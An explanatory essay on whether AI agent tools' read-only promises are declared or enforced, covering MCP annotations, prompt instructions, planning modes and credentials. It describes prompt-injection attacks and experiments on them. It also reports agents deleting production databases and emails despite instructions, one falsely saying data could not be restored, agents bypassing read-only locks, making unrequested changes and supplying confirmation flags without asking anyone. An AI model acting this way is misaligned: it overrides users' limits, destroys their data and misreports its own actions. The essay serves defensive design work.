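# Read-only guarantees for AI agent tools: what is declared and what is enforced

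## What is a read-only promise, and who can make it?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. A tool is a function that runs at the model's request, such as a database query, a file edit or a web search. Some tools only look things up, while others make changes. People who deploy an agent may let it search a database all day without supervision but still want to be told before it deletes a row. They may therefore rely on the claim that a tool is read-only, meaning that it returns data and changes nothing, when deciding how closely to supervise its use.

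Most of the evidence on such claims comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets programs find and call tools offered by separate servers. Its maintainers said the main MCP software libraries were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month when they announced the July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted 29,242 GitHub repositories in the official registry of MCP servers.

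### The path of a tool call

For example, a shop might keep its orders in PostgreSQL, a database system. An employee asks an agent in a chat program for last month's orders. The agent has a tool named `query`, which takes a statement in SQL, the language of such databases, and returns the result.

The model has no connection to the database. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model produces a structured request, other code carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes the same loop. Here, the request is a short piece of text with the name `query` and an argument that begins with SELECT, the SQL command for reading.

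That text goes first to the client application the employee works in, which MCP calls the host. The application already has the details of `query` because it fetched a list of tools from the tool server, with each tool's name, description and input format, and passed the list to the model. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the application also enforces consent and security policy. It can show the employee an approval prompt, which blocks the call until someone answers.

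If nothing stops the call, the application sends it to the tool server, the program that offers `query`. This server may run on the employee's machine or on the internet. Since the July revision, calls over HTTP carry the tool's name in a header, so that a gateway between application and server can route or authorise them without opening the message. This is not much help for `query`, because the header is the same whether the SQL reads the orders or erases them.

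The server extracts the SQL, logs in to the database with a credential (a password, token or database role) and sends the statement. PostgreSQL checks what the credential permits, runs the statement and returns the rows, which pass through the server and application to the model. The server can also ask the employee a question before it acts. It responds to the call with a request for input, and the application relays the question, then resends the call with the answer attached. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), this is called elicitation. Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, welcomed the version in the MCP release as a way to confirm a query that would delete data.

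A promise not to write can be made at five places along this route, each by a different person, and these people may never have spoken to one another. The person who writes the prompt can instruct the model not to make changes, typically in a single line. The tool's author can attach a read-only label, delivered with the tool list, which states that the tool changes nothing. The developer of the client application can have it check each call and block it or ask the user. The operator of the tool server can have it refuse operations that write, or leave the tools for them off its list. The database administrator can issue a credential that lacks the right to write.

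People who build one part of the system tend to count on another part to do the checking. Yao and colleagues describe a database server in the official registry whose tool for dropping a whole database asks the user to confirm. If the client application cannot relay the question, the server drops the database without asking. Cline and LibreChat cannot relay it by default, and neither shows a prompt of its own before such calls, so a user who connects either one to that server with default settings is never asked. Engineers say that a check like this fails open, because the call proceeds when the check cannot take place, whereas a check that fails closed would refuse the call.

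### What counts as a change

MCP defines a read-only tool as one that does not modify its environment. The environment is whatever the tool can reach outside the call, including files, database tables, mailboxes and other companies' systems. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the reference page for the official C# library, gives a stricter definition, under which a read-only tool has no side effects beyond the computing resources it uses and creates, updates or deletes no data in any system. Adding a row or sending an email breaks that promise just as deleting a row does.

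The definition also covers the tool as a whole, so a harmless call is little evidence that the tool is read-only. The shop's `query` tool is not read-only if it would run DROP TABLE, the SQL command that deletes a table and its contents, even if it has run ten thousand SELECT statements.

Very few tools are read-only if the strict wording is taken literally. Many databases log each query, and a log entry is new data in a system. According to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, the `execute_sql` tool for the BigQuery data warehouse labels every query it runs as having come through MCP, so even a plain SELECT leaves a record there.

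Web engineers met the same difficulty with HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages. HTTP classes some kinds of request as "safe", meaning read-only. According to MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, a server may still log a safe request or keep statistics on it, because the client did not ask for those changes. This solves the logging problem, but the test is too lenient for agents because it only settles who is to blame for a change. If an agent asks for a list of a shop's orders and the tool deletes the table, the call passes the test because the agent asked for no change, but the shop has still lost its orders.

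Caches and scratch space are a second borderline case. PostgreSQL has a read-only mode for transactions, which are groups of statements that the database treats as one unit. PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* page says the mode forbids inserting, updating or deleting rows in ordinary tables, every CREATE, ALTER and DROP command, and several other commands. Transactions can still change rows in temporary tables, and the page calls the mode a "high-level notion of read-only that does not prevent all writes to disk". A tool server also writes to disk when it saves a result so it can answer faster later, but few owners would say this breaks a read-only promise.

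A read-only tool can still run up bills. A query that scans a billion rows on a metered service may cost the shop real money without altering a record, and the tool that ran it is still read-only because MCP's strict wording exempts computing resources. Similarly, following an advertising link on the web is formally a read, but it often charges the advertiser's account. Someone who wants protection against bills needs a separate spending limit.

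A useful definition, then, is that a tool is read-only if no call to it changes the records, files, settings or messages that anyone relies on. Changes to logs, caches and charges don't count unless the parties agree otherwise. This definition leaves some borderline cases unclear, but it clearly covers the changes that do serious damage.

A tool that keeps this promise can still contribute to a leak, because an agent that has read private data can send it out through another tool. The maintainers stress this danger in a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog.

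### Declared and enforced

A promise is self-declared when it rests on the word of the party whose behaviour it describes, and externally enforced when a component outside that party's control upholds it. The read-only label is the clearest case of a self-declared promise, since whoever writes the tool also writes the label. The same Model Context Protocol post distinguishes hints, which inform decisions, from contracts, which enforce them. The maintainers argue that if a statement's value depends on its being true, the guarantee belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime. The Model Context Protocol page on tools is consistent with this view. It requires client applications to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and requires servers to implement proper access controls.

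Whether a safeguard is enforced or only declared depends on which party is relying on it. Suppose the tool server inspects each SQL statement and rejects DROP TABLE. For the model, this is external enforcement, because it can reword its request but cannot edit the server's code (unless another tool lets it). The client application can observe only the messages it exchanges with the server, and the server's operator wrote the rule and can change it at any time. For the client, the refusal is therefore another self-declared promise, though one backed by working code.

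*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that an application also relies on the server for its list of tools, and typically exposes all of them to the model. Whoever admits a server therefore admits every tool it advertises, including any it adds later.

HTTP has worked this way for decades. Browsers and search-engine crawlers follow links freely because fetching a page is supposed to be read-only. The web server software cannot enforce that, as MDN notes, so the application behind it has to handle these requests without changing anything. If a site deletes a page whenever someone opens a certain link, the first crawler to follow that link will delete the page.

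If the shop's own administrator issues the tool server a database role that can only read, PostgreSQL enforces the limit against the model, the application and the server. If one company runs both the server and the database, the customer has to trust that company. The user always has to trust some party, and the practical question is whether that party is also the one likely to fail.

### Four ways to fail

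The model can make a mistake, such as misreading the task or deleting a table that it misidentifies as left over from an earlier job. A prompt instruction gives the least protection in this case, because the model that is supposed to follow it is the component making the mistake. The mistake does not affect safeguards outside the model.

An attacker can also hijack the model by prompt injection, which means planting text that the model reads, mistakes for an instruction and follows. In the shop, a customer might type such text into an order's delivery notes, and the model would read it when it fetched the order. Yao and colleagues tested a similar attack by asking agents to list some notes and delete one titled "old draft". Along with the titles, the read-only listing tool returned an instruction to delete a set of tax records as well. Four of the five models tested carried out the extra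 deletion in 479 of 960 runs, ranging from 10 of 240 for Gemma 4 26B to 215 of 240 for GPT-4o-mini. The fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never did. All five were low-cost models and their task already included one deletion, so the rates are weak evidence about a stronger model that has only been reading. The results do show that a tool that writes nothing can trigger a write elsewhere.

The other two failures, a mistake by the tool's author and a mistake in the server's code, can happen even if the model behaves perfectly. An author who thinks of `query` as a way to look things up may label it read-only and forget that SQL also has commands that delete data. This is an easy mistake to make, because running a query can mean much more than reading, as in Google Cloud's documented examples for `execute_sql`, which include DELETE and DROP TABLE. The same mistake can make both the label and the server's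 checks wrong, since one person often writes both.

Finally, the server can be malicious. Whoever runs it can attach a read-only label to a tool that deletes files. Approval prompts offer limited protection because they show the employee what the model sent, and a malicious server can do something else. For example, the model sends a harmless SELECT and the employee approves it, but the server, which holds the credential, sends PostgreSQL a DROP TABLE. PostgreSQL will reject that command only if the credential lacks permission to drop the table.

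### The orders table

Return to the employee who asked for last month's orders. This time the agent calls `query` with the statement `DROP TABLE orders`. Perhaps the model blundered, or perhaps it had just read a poisoned delivery note. Each of the five places offers some chance of saving the table:

- An instruction in the prompt that forbids changes could keep the model from writing the statement at all.
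- A label blocks nothing by itself, but an accurate one would tell the client application that `query` can write.
- The client application could hold the call and show the employee the SQL, which is plainly not a request for a list of orders.
- The tool server could reject the statement, or run every statement in a read-only transaction, where PostgreSQL refuses DROP.
- The credential could belong to a database role with no right to drop the table, and PostgreSQL would then return an error whoever had sent the statement.

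## Does an instruction to the model keep it from writing?

The simplest way to try to make an agent read-only is to tell it not to write. The shop's prompt might say, "Look up whatever you need, but do not change anything." Instructions like this work much of the time, but they only make a harmful call less likely and don't block it if the model makes it anyway.

### What the words do

A language model reads the developer's prompt, the tool definitions, the conversation and the results of earlier calls as a single sequence of tokens, which are small pieces of text. It writes its reply one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on all the text so far. A tool call is a part of that reply written in a fixed format. Developers train models to give weight to instructions, so "do not change anything" makes a reply containing DROP TABLE much less likely, though still possible.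 Google (2026) warns websites that offer tools to browser agents about this risk. Because models process instructions and data together, nobody can guarantee safety inside the model.

Once the model has written a call, no later component reads the prompt. The `query` tool accepts the same SQL with or without the instruction, and the server logs in with the same credential. Even rare failures add up over many calls. If the model sent a destructive statement once in 10,000 calls (an invented figure) and the shop's agent made 1,000 calls a day, the shop could expect one about every ten days.

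Companies that sell agents say that instructions guide the model but do not set its permissions. Anthropic's permissions documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, explains that the program enforces permission rules and the model does not. Instructions in the prompt, or in a project's CLAUDE.md file of standing instructions, affect only what the model tries to do. *Plan work with agents in VS Code*, Microsoft's guide for users of its code editor, includes a sample request that tells the agent not to change project files. The guide explains that this request influences the agent's behaviour but does not change the session's permissions.

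### Planning modes

Many coding agents have a planning mode, in which the agent studies a project and proposes changes before making any. Whether the agent can edit files in this mode depends on the product, though users will probably assume it can't.

As of March 2026, the planning mode in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relied only on an instruction to keep the model from writing (Vaughan, *Planning Mode in Practice*, 2026). In Vaughan's experience the model almost always complied, but no sandbox enforced the instruction, and he advised anyone doing high-stakes work to plan on a throwaway copy of the code. Codex also has a separate read-only mode, whose limits the operating system enforces. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends this mode to people who want to plan without making changes.

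According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's planning mode instructs the model to research and propose changes, and the program also blocks edits until the user approves the plan. Shell commands are harder to sort because the shell can be used both to list files and to delete them. Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands without review. It sends the rest to a second model for review or, if that model is unavailable, to the user.

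Users could easily miss one exception. If someone starts Claude Code with the option to bypass permissions available, planning mode relies mostly on the instruction to keep the model from writing. It no longer blocks edits, and ordinary shell commands run without a permission prompt or review by the second model.

Other products remove the write tools, which is simpler. Google's Gemini CLI limits the agent to a subset of its tools while it plans (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*). Continue, an open-source coding assistant, removes its own tools for editing files and running commands, but its *What is Plan mode?* lists all MCP tools as still available. If the shop's developer connected `query` to Continue and switched to plan mode, the agent could still send DROP TABLE to the database.

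### Three deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from chat requests. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He had also declared a "code and action freeze". The agent deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts.

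The agent then wrote, falsely, that it could not undo the deletion. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covers database changes, and Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin ran it against the agent's advice and recovered his data. News reports widely quoted the agent's account of its own misconduct, but that account is weak evidence of what went wrong, because the agent was also wrong about whether the data still existed.

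Replit's chief executive apologised. According to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, the company's fixes included separating databases and making rollback safer. Both fixes work whether or not the model follows its instructions.

In the second case, from February 2026, the instruction disappeared. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had connected the agent OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary to make room. Yue wrote that during compaction the agent "lost my original instruction", in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog.

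Yue sent three orders to stop within three minutes, but the agent kept deleting her emails. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, reports that hundreds of emails were lost and that Yue had to intervene physically. Her orders were more text for the model to read, and they had no more force than the instruction they were meant to restore. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had also tried to remove every line in the agent's configuration that told it to be proactive. She was an expert and had tested the instruction first, but her test was too small to trigger the failure.

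Two months later PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, lost its production database to an AI agent. Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent, running in the code editor Cursor on Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked. It was working in a staging environment, a copy for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. While trying to fix it, the agent deleted the production data and the backups in nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

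Jeremy Crane, the company's founder, blamed the systems around the model more than the model itself. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the hosting company's interface let one call erase a storage volume and its backups without confirmation, and that the agent had found a token whose permissions extended well beyond the staging environment. Crane has an obvious interest in blaming those systems, but his view is hard to dispute, because a token limited to staging would have stopped the deletion whatever the model did.

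### How often agents break a stated limit

Incidents make the news because something went wrong, so they can't show how often instructions fail. Several experiments from 2026 measured the failure rate, which varied greatly with the model and the situation.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) started from 100 real coding sessions and had a second model continue each one, playing both the user and the computer. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a particular file and received a read-only error. When no rule covered read-only files, the three models tested tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. Most treated the error as a fault to repair, for instance by changing the file's permissions.

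The researchers then added a standing project instruction not to edit read-only files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped trying completely, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, it cited the rule and wrote in its reasoning, "I'm told not to modify it, I need to work around it." In another, it tried to unlock the file, reread the rule, and put its change somewhere else.

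So one sentence eliminated the behaviour in two models and reduced it in the third, where it remained substantial. Zero cases in 100 is also compatible with a true rate of two or three per cent, which is high for an agent that works all day.

Lim and Neo also tested a limit that users tend to leave unstated, which is that a model should not make changes when it is only asked a question. The simulated user asked, for example, why some code was slow. Kimi K3 still made changes in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. A DeepSeek model judged every session and may have judged DeepSeek V4 Pro differently because the two are related, but that would not affect the gap between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

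Pressure from the user can make a model break an instruction it otherwise follows. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) used an airline customer-service test in which the prompt requires the agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. When simulated customers cooperated, Claude Haiku 5.5 never broke the rule in 50 tasks. In a second test, the customers responded to the first request for confirmation by impatiently telling the agent to get on with it, but would still say yes if asked again. Haiku made changes without a yes in 29 of 128 runs, and the older gpt-4.1 did so in 13 of 50.

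The test's scoring missed most of these violations because it compares the final state of the database with the expected one. In the first round with Haiku, 8 of the 13 offending runs received full marks because the booking ended up correct. A company that judges its agent by results could therefore fail to notice that the agent regularly breaks a rule in its prompt.

Sikaroudi compared this with a version of the agent whose software withheld the write tools until the customer's latest message contained a yes. That version made no unconfirmed changes. The test design partly guarantees this result, because the software and the scoring use the same crude keyword test for consent, which "yes, but not that one" would pass. The comparison still shows the difference between asking the model to wait for confirmation and withholding the tools until it arrives. With Haiku, the restricted agent completed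 slightly fewer tasks (105 against 112 of 128), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Models can also become less reliable at following instructions in long sessions, and prohibitions such as "do not write" may be affected most. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested models on a mixture of rules while they investigated a simulated server fault. Some rules required an action, such as including an incident number in every response, and others prohibited one, such as using bullet points. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but included the incident number every time. Two other models showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all its rules throughout.

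Failures rose with the amount of text in the conversation rather than the number of turns. Tool definitions count towards that text, so connecting more MCP servers could weaken an instruction even if its wording stays the same. Repeating the rules partway through the conversation restored compliance.

It is unclear how far this applies to deletions, because models often use bullet points by habit but few habitually drop database tables. The models also read the rules in a file on the second turn, and rules in a system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, might hold up better. Even so, the result suggests a second way an instruction can fail in a long session. Yue's instruction was no longer in the conversation, while Gamage's rules were still there but had less effect.

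### Planted instructions and confirmation flags

All these agents were working for an honest user on data that contained no malicious instructions. Prompt injection is harder to resist because it adds a second set of instructions to the model's input, and only the model's training determines which set it follows.

In the note-deletion experiment by Yao and colleagues, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of software kit used to build the agent. The planted text took four forms: a note supposedly from the account's owner, a standard wording from earlier injection research, a routine housekeeping rule and an error message. The researchers tested four kits, none of which asked a person before a deletion. With the four susceptible models, agents built with each kit made the extra deletion in 105 to 126 of 240 runs.

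The user in these runs had not forbidden further deletions. The results therefore show how readily a model follows instructions in data, and don't show whether an explicit ban would have stopped it. But a ban would have been one more sentence in the same stream of tokens, conflicting with the planted text.

Some tool authors require a confirmation flag as a safeguard: the tool refuses to delete anything unless the call includes an extra argument such as `confirm=true`. The flag resembles the "Are you sure?" box in ordinary software, except that the model fills in the answer. Yao and colleagues ran part of their experiment against a server with such a flag, and both the tool's definition and its refusal message named it. When the planted text did not mention the flag, the models supplied it themselves and completed 127 of 169 attempted deletions. When the text did mention it, they completed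 172 of 175.

The flag had some effect. Mistral Small 2603 completed only 17 of 35 attempts when the planted text left out the flag, compared with all 43 on a server with no flag. The extra step gives the model another chance to stop, but it does not require a person's approval. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resisted every planted instruction, but when it carried out the deletion that the user did want, it set the flag on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, without asking the user and before the server had asked for confirmation. `confirm=true` in a server log is therefore not evidence that a person confirmed the action. Many servers still rely on the flag. Yao and colleagues found 100 tools that normally ask a person for confirmation but accept the flag instead when the client application cannot relay the question.

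### What an instruction is good for

Instructions are easy to write, and they can express limits that no permission system has a setting for. An editor can tell an agent to leave alone any paragraph the lawyers have approved. File permissions can't capture that, because the approval may exist only in an email that the agent has read. The shop can tell its agent to stop and ask if a request seems odd, an instruction that takes judgement to apply.

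There is also direct evidence that spelling out limits helps. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code ordinary tasks, such as tidying a folder, and placed traps nearby, such as the only copy of some passwords. They ran 76 scenarios with three models, with and without a passage in the prompt setting out what the agent was allowed to do. Agents overstepped in 0 to 3.9% of runs with the passage and 15.8 to 21.1% without it.

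That estimate is probably too high for typical work, because the researchers picked these scenarios by hand. In a larger set that varied several other features at once, the effect for one model shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. The software around the model made a bigger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. Yao and colleagues found little difference among their four kits, which fits this result because none of those kits stopped to ask.

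Instructions are also useful alongside enforcement, because an agent that understands a block has less reason to try to remove it or abandon the task. Lim and Neo's locked file was already read-only, but without an explanation the models took the lock for a malfunction and set about removing it. The instruction told them that somebody had locked the file on purpose. Sikaroudi had a related problem with agents without write tools, which gave up and transferred impatient customers to a human. He added three sentences telling the agent to explain that it needed a clear yes and to ask again. In the gpt-4.1 runs that followed, the agent with these sentences transferred 7 customers and the standard agent transferred 11. Sikaroudi did not run one model both with and without the sentences, so they may not be why the number was lower.

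The instruction in the shop's prompt mainly guards against the model's own mistakes. It makes them rarer, but how much rarer depends on the model, the length of the session and how insistent the user is. It may help a little against an attacker who hides instructions in a delivery note, but the model may follow the attacker's instructions instead.

If the `query` tool is wrongly labelled read-only, an instruction not to change data can still help, because the model writes the SQL and can recognise that DROP TABLE makes a change. But a model following the instruction could still call a tool named `refresh_report` that overwrites last month's figures without disclosing it. The instruction gives no protection against a malicious server, which can delete the table even when the model obeys.

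## What does a tool's read-only label say, and why is it only a hint?

The read-only label goes to the client application, unlike a prompt instruction, which works on the model. The application receives the label with the tool list, before the model has called anything, and can use it to decide which calls need the user's approval. According to *Add documentation for tool annotations*, an early addition to MCP's documentation, one purpose of labels is to inform the user interface "without affecting model context". An application that acts on an accurate label can therefore hold a write for the user's approval even after an attacker has hijacked the model.

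### The four fields

MCP's own term for these labels is annotations. All of them are optional. Four describe a tool's behaviour, and each of the four is either true or false. Model Context Protocol (2025) defines them in the schema for the November 2025 revision, which sets out the exact form of every message:

| Field | Meaning when true | Value to assume if missing | Relevant to a read-only tool? |
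|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | – |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates (false means it only adds) | true | No |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | No |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | true | Yes |

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` mean nothing when `readOnlyHint` is true, because a tool that changes nothing cannot destroy anything and can run twice without harm. `openWorldHint` still matters, because a read-only tool such as web search brings back text that strangers wrote.

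The shop could offer a narrower tool than `query`, one that takes a month instead of arbitrary SQL. Its definition might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "list_orders",
  "title": "List orders",
  "description": "List the orders placed in a given month",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "month": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["month"]
  },
  "annotations": {
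    "readOnlyHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

The author has left out the two fields that don't apply. The original `query` tool also accepts DROP TABLE, so it would need `readOnlyHint` set to false, or no label at all.

The fields are cruder than their names suggest. An example in the early documentation sets `idempotentHint` to true for a `delete_file` tool, since deleting the same file again has no further effect. The field means that a program can retry a failed call, even though the original call may do harm. `destructiveHint` separates tools that only add things from tools that may overwrite or delete them, but it doesn't indicate whether an action can be reversed. A tool that sends email only adds a message to somebody's inbox, so its author could reasonably call it non-destructive even though nobody can take the email back.

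`openWorldHint` is the vaguest of the four. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March post on the Model Context Protocol blog, point out that "external" might mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the user's own machine. The early documentation gives a database as an example of a closed system, so `list_orders` can reasonably set the hint to false. But the orders contain delivery notes typed by customers, and this correct label would not warn that one of those notes may come from an attacker.

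An author can also set both `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint` to true, which is contradictory. An application that follows the schema exactly will ignore `destructiveHint` and treat the tool as read-only, which is the less cautious reading. It would do better to treat the tool as unlabelled, because the contradiction suggests the author was careless.

### Why a missing label counts as a warning

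An application that follows the defaults assumes the worst about an unlabelled tool: that it writes, may delete things, is unsafe to repeat and reaches external systems.

A label may be missing because the tool is dangerous, because its author had never heard of labels, or because the server is older than the labels. If the application wrongly treats `list_orders` as a writing tool, the employee has to click through a needless prompt, but if it wrongly treats `query` as read-only, the shop can lose its orders. The defaults treat an unlabelled tool as one that writes, so an author who wants fewer prompts has to add the label.

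A lot of code treats a missing true-or-false value as false. This is correct for `readOnlyHint` and `idempotentHint`, but wrong for the other two fields, where it makes a tool seem safer than developers should assume. The Model Context Protocol library for C# avoids this error by keeping "unspecified" as a separate third value, and its reference page gives the value developers should assume in that case.

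Making labels optional kept things easy for server authors, but according to the Model Context Protocol post, many servers ship without labels, and applications vary in how strictly they follow the cautious defaults.

### The dispute in 2025

The 26 March 2025 revision of the specification added labels. Model Context Protocol (2025) lists them among that revision's four major changes, along with a new authorisation framework.

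Reviewers objected to these labels when they were first proposed. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's two creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but asked what a client could do with a flag it knew it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, went further and argued that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers entirely, even `title`, the display name, which was then one of the annotations.

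According to the Model Context Protocol post, the outcome was a compromise in which the specification would call every label a hint and require applications to treat hints as untrusted by default. Each application would then determine how much weight to give them, based on the information it had about the server.

The defaults make Hosmer's position stronger than it may look. An application that ignores a server's labels must treat all of that server's tools as unlabelled, which means assuming the worst about them. Because every default is already the cautious value, a behaviour label can only repeat the default or indicate that less caution is needed, and an attacker will always choose the second. Ignoring an untrusted server's behaviour labels therefore makes an application somewhat less convenient but no less safe.

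The compromise kept much of Hosmer's view. The main loss was the ban on displaying labels from untrusted servers. Model Context Protocol's *Variable ToolAnnotationsSchema*, a reference page for the official TypeScript library, still advises clients never to base decisions about tool use on those labels. It also says that even the title may be inaccurate.

The early documentation was even stricter in one respect. It said not to rely on labels for security decisions and made no exception for trusted servers. Its list of best practices is a little less strict and rules out only security-critical decisions based solely on labels. A developer who read both that page and the schema in 2025 could have found two different rules for an employer's server.

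### The rule today

The current Model Context Protocol specification states on its tools page that "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025), part of the November 2025 revision, has the same sentence, and the revision of 28 July 2026 kept it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, which lists the July revision's changes, contains nothing about behaviour labels.

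Under the specification's conventions, "MUST" is a formal requirement only when it appears in capitals. Even so, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), the overview of the November revision, says that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles. An application that skips the prompt for every tool with a read-only label, regardless of who wrote the label, breaks the rule, but its messages are still valid, so the server cannot detect the violation.

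Under a principle in the same overview, host applications must obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. If that means consent to every call, a read-only label can't serve its main use, which is to let the host skip the prompt. But this "must" is in lower case, and the page on tools only recommends confirmation prompts. The maintainers evidently don't read the principle so strictly, since in their March post they give skipping the confirmation dialog as the example of what `readOnlyHint` is for.

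The texts are compatible if a user can consent in advance to a whole tool or a whole server. That reading is sensible, but it has a drawback. The overview also calls for users to understand what a tool does before they authorise it, and most of what they can learn comes from the title, description and labels that the server supplies.

### What the maintainers think labels are for

The March 2026 post is the fullest answer yet to Spahr-Summers. Its authors are Ola Hungerford (an MCP maintainer), Sam Morrow (GitHub) and Luca Chang (Amazon Web Services).

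Hungerford and colleagues see approval prompts as the most common use of these labels. If a user asks an agent to clean up old files and the agent tries to call `delete_file`, the application can list the files to be deleted and wait for approval, while a read-only tool from a trusted server runs without a prompt. Labels can also help people understand a tool without running it, or serve as input to a policy engine, software that applies an organisation's rules to each call. One such rule might block open-world tools in any session that has already accessed private data. Hungerford and colleagues argue that the label need not be perfectly reliable for a policy engine, as long as the engine checks it against other signals.

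They also acknowledge that a label can't stop a server from deliberately mislabeling its tools. Anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out should use network controls or a sandbox. A label doesn't make the model better at resisting prompt injection, because it is fixed text attached to the tool's definition. At most, the application could use the label to treat the session as tainted after a certain tool runs, and then ask for approval more often.

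A tool's risk also depends on what else the agent can use, which a label on a single tool can't capture. The Model Context Protocol post uses Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Researchers demonstrated one such attack with a malicious description in a Google Calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. A calendar tool that only fetches events would be correctly labeled read-only, but in that attack it would still have delivered the malicious description to the agent.

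By March 2026, MCP's contributors had filed five proposals for further labels or closely related features. GitHub and OpenAI wrote the one on trust and sensitivity after finding gaps while using MCP in production. None of the five appears in the list of changes for July. An interest group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic planned to consider whether a tool's results should also come with labels, and whether some labels should be set when the tool runs. Setting labels at run time would suit `query`, which currently has the same label whether it runs SELECT or DROP TABLE.

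### Hint or contract

Hungerford and her co-authors suggest five questions for sorting these proposals. The last, "Is it a hint or a contract?", applies their distinction between informing a decision and enforcing it. A proposal fails this test if its label is useful only when it is true. Hints work best when they remain useful even though some servers get them wrong.

`readOnlyHint` itself passes this test only where something else limits the damage from a wrong label. Applications mainly use the label to skip a prompt, which is only a good idea if the label is true. The post itself says that a read-only label from an untrusted server gives an application nothing to act on. If the shop's server logs in with a database role that can only read, a wrong label on `query` only leads to a confusing error message. If the role can write, an application that skips the prompt is treating a hint as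 a contract.

The post treats a display title, by contrast, as useful from any server. Suppose the shop's employee connects a server from an unknown developer, and it offers a tool titled "List orders" with `readOnlyHint` set to true. If the application shows the title in its menu and the title is poor, the employee is confused for a moment. If the application acts on the read-only label, it runs the tool without asking her first, and she may lose her only chance to stop a deletion.

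Hosmer still had a point about titles. Under the November 2025 schema, an application that needs a display name uses the tool's title first and falls back on its internal name. A malicious author can therefore give the title "List orders" to a tool called `delete_orders`, and an employee who sees only the title in an approval prompt may well agree to the call, which is worse than a bad display name. But ignoring titles would not help much. An application has to display something, and everything it could display comes from the server, including the internal name, which the same author could have set to `list_orders`.

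A tool that a stranger has labeled read-only is probably more likely to be read-only than one without the label, because most strangers are presumably honest. That is enough evidence for sorting tools in a menu. The label doesn't protect against an attacker, though, because he can easily set the field to true, and his label then looks exactly like an honest one.

### Who counts as trusted

The specification's rule depends on the phrase "trusted server", which neither the tools page nor the overview defines. It could mean that the operator is honest, or that the operator knows what the tools do. An honest developer can still mislabel `query`, and a rule that exempts trusted servers from distrust does nothing about that mistake.

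An application must also know which server it is dealing with. The Model Context Protocol page on tools warns that the name a server reports for itself may not be unique and that applications should not use it to tell servers apart. The page also allows a server to change its list of tools over time, so trusting a server now means trusting labels that its operator may write later.

According to the Model Context Protocol post, most applications treat installing a server as a sign of trust and draw no further distinctions. The post favors drawing them. It argues that a company running its own servers behind a login has good reason to base policy on their labels, while someone who has installed a random server from the internet does not. But it describes such distinctions as an opportunity for designers more than a feature that many products have.

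If installing a server is enough to make it trusted, the rule has almost no effect. An application only receives labels from servers that somebody has connected to it, so those servers would all count as trusted. Its developers could let it rely on every label and still claim that it complies.

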